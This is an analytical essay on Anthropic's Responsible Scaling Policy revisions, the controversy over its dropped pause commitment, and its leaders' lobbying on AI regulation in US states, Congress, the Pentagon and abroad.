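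The policy now in force is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and keeps the structure of 3.0. Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". It uses ASLs only as names for safeguards it already has, and no longer defines them in advance for future models.

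Anthropic now has two thresholds for biological weapons. The first still covers help for people with basic technical training, and Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections against this. The second covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could guide such a project.

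Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model crosses that second threshold make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not get catastrophic help from the model, whether by using it or by stealing it. That would probably require security that could stop most state hackers. Anthropic's own plan for a future Claude that crosses the threshold is more modest. It would extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more kinds of use, work out which routes to a weapon were most worrying, and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected a comparable threshold to require ASL-4, and would have had to hold the model back until it met that standard. Under version 3.4, it can release the model with the weaker protections if it explains why.

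Anthropic would explain itself in a Risk Report, an assessment of risks and safeguards that it publishes every three to six months. The report must cover how much risk remains after safeguards, whether Anthropic meets its own recommendations to the industry, and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If the argument rests heavily on other companies' models being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models as well as public ones. It makes its case on misalignment in numbered claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists ways the claims could be wrong. It also includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

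Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it grades itself on but does not count as firm commitments. One goal, set in February, was to find jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers. This is real progress in the biological case, and it did not require a pause.

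The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much of it that a reader could not properly judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. The same definition applies to the commitments to delay that remain in an appendix. One applies if Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else, and another if all its serious competitors have strong safeguards and it does not. A model that was very dangerous in biology but unremarkable at AI research would therefore trigger neither compulsory outside review nor a promised delay, although the Trust can ask for a review of any report.

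### The dispute over the pause commitment

Many people had thought, with reason, that the old pause commitment was binding. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, had called the commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". After the change, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post wrote that in almost every conversation about the matter, Anthropic employees had presented the RSP as an explicit commitment and said that people should "absolutely hold Anthropic accountable" to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders believed the company had broken its word, and asked: "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

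Karnofsky had described the policy differently in the post itself, saying the first goal of such policies had been to make developers work urgently on safeguards. "This doesn’t rely on commitments being ironclad," he wrote, only on a company finding it embarrassing to fall short. Some outsiders had read the policy that way much earlier. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* thought the company had presented the RSP misleadingly because it never strictly required a pause.

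The text gives some support to both sides. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces an escape clause through the versions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the clause to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So by 2026 the commitment was already conditional, but only readers who found the footnote would know it. Embarrassment, as Karnofsky describes it, also works only if people believe the company has promised something. Anthropic got credit for a firm promise, and Williams and Freund fault it for not correcting that impression.

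Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could require very costly safeguards or a halt. They think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it would not keep. They also value the Risk Reports, which explain decisions about internal models in a way that no other frontier company does.

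Williams and Freund also think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. They do not expect the same effect from a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release. In their view, Anthropic could have promised minimum spending on its safety goals, or board approval before it releases very capable models, with little sacrifice. Instead, the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they call "grading its own homework".

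Their verdict seems right about honesty but a little generous about the exchange, in which Anthropic gave up a rule about what it would do and adopted rules about what it would publish. Publishing reports helps only if someone who reads them has the power to respond.

### How far the model spread

The RSP's approach has spread well beyond Anthropic. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the first. Some companies have also built classifiers against biological weapons.

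Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such practices spread through hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. This probably has some effect, but there were other pressures. METR was promoting the idea across the industry, the British government was recommending it, and many companies agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit to write such a policy. Anthropic went first and gave the others a text to work from, but some version of the practice would quite likely have spread without it.

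Lawmakers have taken up the idea as well. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act call for frontier developers to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic meets these duties with a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so that it can still revise the RSP freely. The company says the RSP was meant to help bring about laws like these. Publishing a framework has spread much more widely than the promise to stop, which Anthropic itself has now dropped. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

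### Whether the policy binds its author

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic has published every version and a dated log of the changes.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 tests before it trained a model that needed ASL-3. It dropped that promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could replace an entry-level researcher. That threshold called for a formal case that the company had made the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks later, though Anthropic had by then published a report on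 sabotage risks that served some of the same purpose.

Each change had a reasonable explanation, and people tend to notice a rule's faults when they are about to apply it. But a company trying to escape its rules would make changes at about the same times, and an outsider cannot easily tell the difference.

The strongest evidence that Anthropic is not trying to avoid its own rules is that it declared its remaining threshold for AI research met on 10 November 2026, when it could have waited for firmer proof. The threshold is met if the company sees or expects AI to double the pace of AI progress. As Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic based the declaration on what it expected from future models. It did not think that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

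METR had by then reviewed part of the August Risk Report with access to the unredacted text. It thought the public version understated the acceleration, and calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, very close to the twofold threshold. Outside readers could not have made that calculation, so the review added to what they could learn from the report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. The November declaration appeared in an amendment to Anthropic's stock market prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement of it. Investors, who are protected by securities law, got the news in a form that the RSP had not secured for the public.

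On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it had also delayed training. The company was holding models back nine months after dropping its promise to pause. It had done something similar with Mythos in April, although the RSP has no threshold for hacking ability.

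These decisions suggest that the people running Anthropic are willing to give up some revenue for safety, and that the written policy influenced them less than one might expect. Their willingness is reassuring as long as they remain in charge and can afford the loss. Under the old RSP, an outsider could at least look up which ability was supposed to trigger a pause and which safeguards would end it, but the company decides both when a pause is voluntary. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but in the same essay he proposes laws on risk assessment, auditing and the pace of AI development, which Anthropic's board could not vote to rewrite.

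## Persuading governments, in Washington and abroad

The laws that Amodei proposed in November 2026 go far beyond what Clark was asking for three years earlier. On 18 July 2023 Clark briefed the UN Security Council at its first debate on AI. He mainly wanted governments to be able to test the technology. According to the Council's record of its *9381st meeting* (2023), he told members that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors". He said there were no agreed standards for testing frontier models, so companies knew more than the officials who were supposed to hold them accountable. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had just welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI. Clark did not ask for one, and warned that regulation would fail if it started from grand ideas without measurements to support them.

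Clark also worried about corporate power. He asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of labour that companies could sell at the speed of a computer, and to consider how much political influence this would give them. When he published the speech on his website as *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (2023), he added that solving safety without solving the concentration of power might not mean much, because society would become so unstable. Testing doesn't really address this, because the company keeps the model and the income from it even if a government knows exactly what the model can do. Clark promised to write more on the subject, but his testimony to Congress two years later hardly touched on it.

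Clark did get some of the testing he wanted. In August 2024 Anthropic signed a voluntary agreement that lets a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test its models before and after release. Britain had set up a similar institute the year before. Clark had told Politico in spring 2024 that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. That autumn, however, the two institutes jointly tested a new Claude model before its release. The agreements give officials information but no veto, and Clark assured Congress that Anthropic kept "full autonomy over when and whether to release" its systems.

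### What Clark asked of Congress

Clark testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025. In his written *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he said that it might be possible to build powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, that America could win the race to build it, and that winning would not be enough without safety. He wanted Congress to strengthen export controls on advanced chips, pay for more federal testing, and get AI into government agencies faster.

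Clark argued for export controls on the grounds that AI competition depends on computing power and that governments can withhold chips. His evidence came partly from Anthropic's tests of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Anthropic estimated that R1 was about six months behind the American frontier when it came out. In a test of speeding up another model's training, an updated version of R1 achieved a median improvement of 8.5 per cent, compared with 200 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 400 per cent for an experienced human engineer. But Clark also reported that R1 beat the latest Claude models on the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons.

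A six-month gap is fairly small, given that the first controls dated from 2022. In written answers that September, Clark explained the gap by saying that DeepSeek had probably bought its chips before the government tightened the rules in October 2023. He cited its founder's admission that it had a quarter of its rivals' computing power. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst who testified alongside him, also supported the controls but warned that they would not be enough because China would get better at making its own technology.

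In the September answers, Clark objected to the government's decision to license Nvidia's H20 chip for sale to China, arguing that its fast memory made it especially good at running models. Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of 2025. In December, Chhabra (2025) was still arguing in Senate testimony for Anthropic that access to chips was the most important factor the United States could control.

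The third request would have helped Anthropic's sales. Clark proposed giving every federal employee an AI assistant, approving whole families of models instead of each version, and letting agencies buy directly from AI laboratories. Anthropic had already supplied special Claude models to all 18 US intelligence agencies. He argued, correctly, that using AI would teach the government about it, but Anthropic's commercial interest may also have led him to give the request higher priority.

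Members also asked about safety and speed. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), the transcript of a hearing by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Dusty Johnson worried that more of one meant less of the other. Clark answered that "so far, we do not see there being a tradeoff here". Asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow America down, Mahnken said "Absolutely." He seems to have been right, since seventeen months later Anthropic was holding back new models so that its safeguards could catch up.

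Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Clark told the committee that there must be a federal framework, which could start with transparency, and that states should remain free to act until there was one. He feared that an accident with no law in place would lead to extreme overregulation. Amodei had called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, because it would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a national policy. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* described the company's opposition to the budget bill that contained the moratorium. The moratorium failed, though Anthropic was only one of many opponents.

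### The Washington operation

Much of Clark's lobbying consisted of telling politicians what AI would be like in a year. In September 2025 he and Amodei prepared to visit House and Senate leaders and committee heads. Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* reports that Clark found the speed of change the hardest thing to convey, because it is "almost without precedent". Anthropic was then earning about $5 billion a year, which Clark called "small potatoes compared to where it'll be in a year". By August 2026 the figure had reached $65 billion. Forecasts like this, which lawmakers could check before the next election, probably did more for his credibility than any argument about superintelligence.

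Anthropic planned to double its Washington staff and open an official office there in 2026 because it had outgrown a shared workspace. It hired lobbying firms with ties to both parties. In February 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). These steps gave it access but did not prevent the two worst disputes it has had with a government, both of which came within the next few months.

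### Four state bills

With no federal law expected, the states did most of the legislating. California's SB 1047 came first, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to publish a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent large-scale disasters. The Institute for Law & AI considered these requirements very light. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

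In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei has since explained that the company was so careful in those years because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so an early law might impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Anthropic settled on transparency legislation, which makes AI developers publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Lawmakers could then use this evidence to write more precise rules. SB 53, a narrower California bill, took roughly this approach, and Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it became law in September 2025. Clark told Axios that he would have preferred a federal law, but with so little time "you've got to try some shots that are available to you".

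He had been much less supportive of New York's RAISE Act. After the legislature passed it in June 2025, Clark wrote on X that its definitions were too broad, that its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short, and that companies might get no chance to fix a problem before the state punished them. He also said it could bring multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which was "a real risk to smaller companies".

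Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that this was misleading. The bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, and courts usually reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Financial firms already had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Bores thought a guaranteed chance to fix violations would make the law toothless.

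Bores had a much stronger argument about small companies, since a firm with $100 million to spend on training is not small in any useful sense. Clark's other complaints were more reasonable, but the timing was unfortunate because industry groups were campaigning for a veto. One of them called the bill an "eviction notice" for New York's start-ups, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. Clark had not asked for a veto, but he had given the groups' weakest argument the support of a safety-minded company.

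Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of RAISE that December. It followed California's law more closely and cut the maximum fines, but kept the 72-hour deadline. Amodei now lists RAISE among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. That may fairly describe the final months, but it leaves out the concerns about the bill that the company's head of policy had raised in June.

Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which California and New York do not (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), so a company with a weak framework could presumably still pass. Latham & Watkins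 (2026) put the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

Anthropic also supported the Illinois bill. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so their laws matter well beyond their borders. These laws are the most solid result of Anthropic's lobbying, although it is hard to say how much credit the company deserves. The fines are tiny compared with its revenue and would probably worry it less than the publicity.

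### From transparency to binding rules

By June 2026 Amodei had decided that transparency was not enough. Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking had convinced him that the risks were now real, and he proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those four dangers, with protections against political favouritism.

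The same week, Anthropic told Congress not to override state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law, as The American Bazaar (2026) reported. President Trump wanted Congress to override the state laws.

Amodei's proposal is hard to reconcile with Clark's 2024 essay against licensing, because a rule that lets an agency keep a model off the market is a licence in most important respects. Clark's essay had left him some room to change his position, and by June 2026 he was calling for a regulatory framework. He compared AI to the oil boom of the last century, which in his view had needed sensible policy to keep the public's confidence, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s Jack Clark calls for ability to slow down AI progression* (2026). New evidence is a good reason to change one's mind, but the ratchet he had warned about would apply to an AI aviation authority as much as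 to any other agency. Limiting its powers to four risks only helps if later governments keep those limits.

Anthropic has not yet secured the federal law it wants. On 30 November, Amodei published another essay asking for one, and Nitzberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* that the company's shares rose sharply the same day. The rise suggests that investors do not expect regulation to ruin the company.

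### The charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied to Clark's "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks thought a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies in a race with China. He denied that the administration was persecuting Anthropic, pointing out that it had just approved Claude for government use (Fortune, 2025).

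Amodei gave a fuller answer, saying that the company agreed with the administration on most of AI policy and would keep speaking up when it disagreed. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) noted that Anthropic still wanted a national standard. Clark had used the same phrase as Sacks, "regulatory capture", at the UN, where he warned that it would happen if governments could not test AI for themselves. In *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings* (2025), Kirsten Martin of Carnegie Mellon University suggested another reason for the hostility, saying that when one big company accepts regulation, "it makes everyone in the industry look selfish".

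In August 2026, after leaving the post, Sacks repeated the charge on a podcast he co-hosts, where the investor Gavin Baker had criticised Amodei's vision for Anthropic. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain size. Sacks then wrote that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and that models would wait in long lines for approval while China's developers carried on. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, sided mostly with Amodei, noting that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000.

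Sacks's charge fits the state laws badly, because they exempt start-ups and their costs fall on Anthropic and a handful of rivals that are just as able to pay. It fits compulsory testing somewhat better, because a company that already employs hundreds of people on safety would find the tests easier than a newcomer that had just grown large enough to need them. But Sacks was complaining about safety rules, and two of Clark's other requests would have helped Anthropic more directly. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and faster government purchasing would bring it customers.

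### The Pentagon and the White House

The dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use Claude. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, wanted Claude available for "all lawful use", as the Hoover Institution's summary put it. Anthropic refused to allow its use for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that can shut a supplier out of defence work, and Anthropic sued in March.

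Elected officials command the armed forces, so the government had a serious point in questioning whether an unelected software supplier should be able to forbid what Congress and the courts allow. Anthropic could answer that existing law was not written for machines that can watch a whole population, and that any supplier may decline to sell something. The government's case looks weakest on the label, because the Pentagon could have bought its AI elsewhere without imposing it. In The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026), even a former AI adviser to the Trump White House argued that the conflict was dangerous.

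Anthropic's position predated the dispute. In September 2025, Clark told the House committee that humans should stay involved in high-risk decisions and that oversight was an important safeguard at the technology's present stage. He did not oppose military AI as such. In a June 2026 interview with Reason, he said he expected AI to help armed forces with paperwork and logistics, and also to give them new weapons that governments and citizens would have to debate.

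Anthropic briefed the Trump administration on Mythos while suing part of it, as Clark confirmed at a Semafor conference in April (*Anthropic co-founder confirms the company briefed the Trump administration on Mythos*). The briefing was consistent with his earlier argument about measurement. Anthropic was still challenging the designation in court in mid-October, according to Huxiu's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026).

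Then in June the administration made Anthropic block foreign access to its two leading models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials were probably worried about hacking, and Anthropic had given them the argument for restricting access. Amodei had written that month that such models were tools of "global and national strategic consequence", and Clark had asked Congress a year earlier for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". Clark had wanted to keep powerful models from adversaries, but the government cut off allies too.

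The restriction was temporary, but it had lasting effects. Kahn reports that the British government began working out what losing access to American frontier models would cost Britain, and people there argued more urgently for building their own. Clark had told Congress in 2025 that America could build a global platform on its own technology as long as it was secure, but it is harder to persuade a country to rely on that technology when it has just been cut off from it.

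### Abroad

Clark's international work began before these disputes. He helped lead an OECD group that devised a way of classifying AI systems, served as an expert for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, and now sits on the ITU's AI for Good commission. These bodies give advice and write reports but cannot require companies to do any testing, and so far the voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes have had more practical effect.

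In October 2026 Clark spoke twice in Bangkok, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. On the 16th he told a panel that governments regulate his children's toys more than the "literal super intelligence" he works with. He said that letting AI companies operate without robust laws was like letting a race car loose on the streets at night without brakes. The next day he told economists and bankers in a lecture that the singularity, a period of runaway technological change, had begun. Clark (2026) published the text in *Import AI 477* and wrote in his introduction that he was trying to be clear about "my own culpability".

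At the panel, Clark also said that Trump opposed regulating AI and that China did not, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026). The contrast has some basis. China issued rules on generative AI in 2023, which Clark praised at the UN, and its rules on labelling AI-made content are stricter than America's. But he had also told Congress that DeepSeek tested its models for agreement with Communist Party doctrine and did no other safety work. So far, Chinese regulation seems to have been stricter about what a chatbot may say than about whether it will help someone make a weapon.

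The comparison was still striking, because at the 2025 hearing Clark had used China as his reason for America to hurry and described it as a country whose models could not be trusted. By October 2026 he was using it to embarrass Washington into regulating. Both arguments could work on an American politician, but Sacks had already given the obvious reply that China will not accept the constraints Anthropic wants. Clark would need to show that China is willing to restrict dangerous abilities as well as politically awkward opinions, and the DeepSeek tests he took to Congress are evidence against that.
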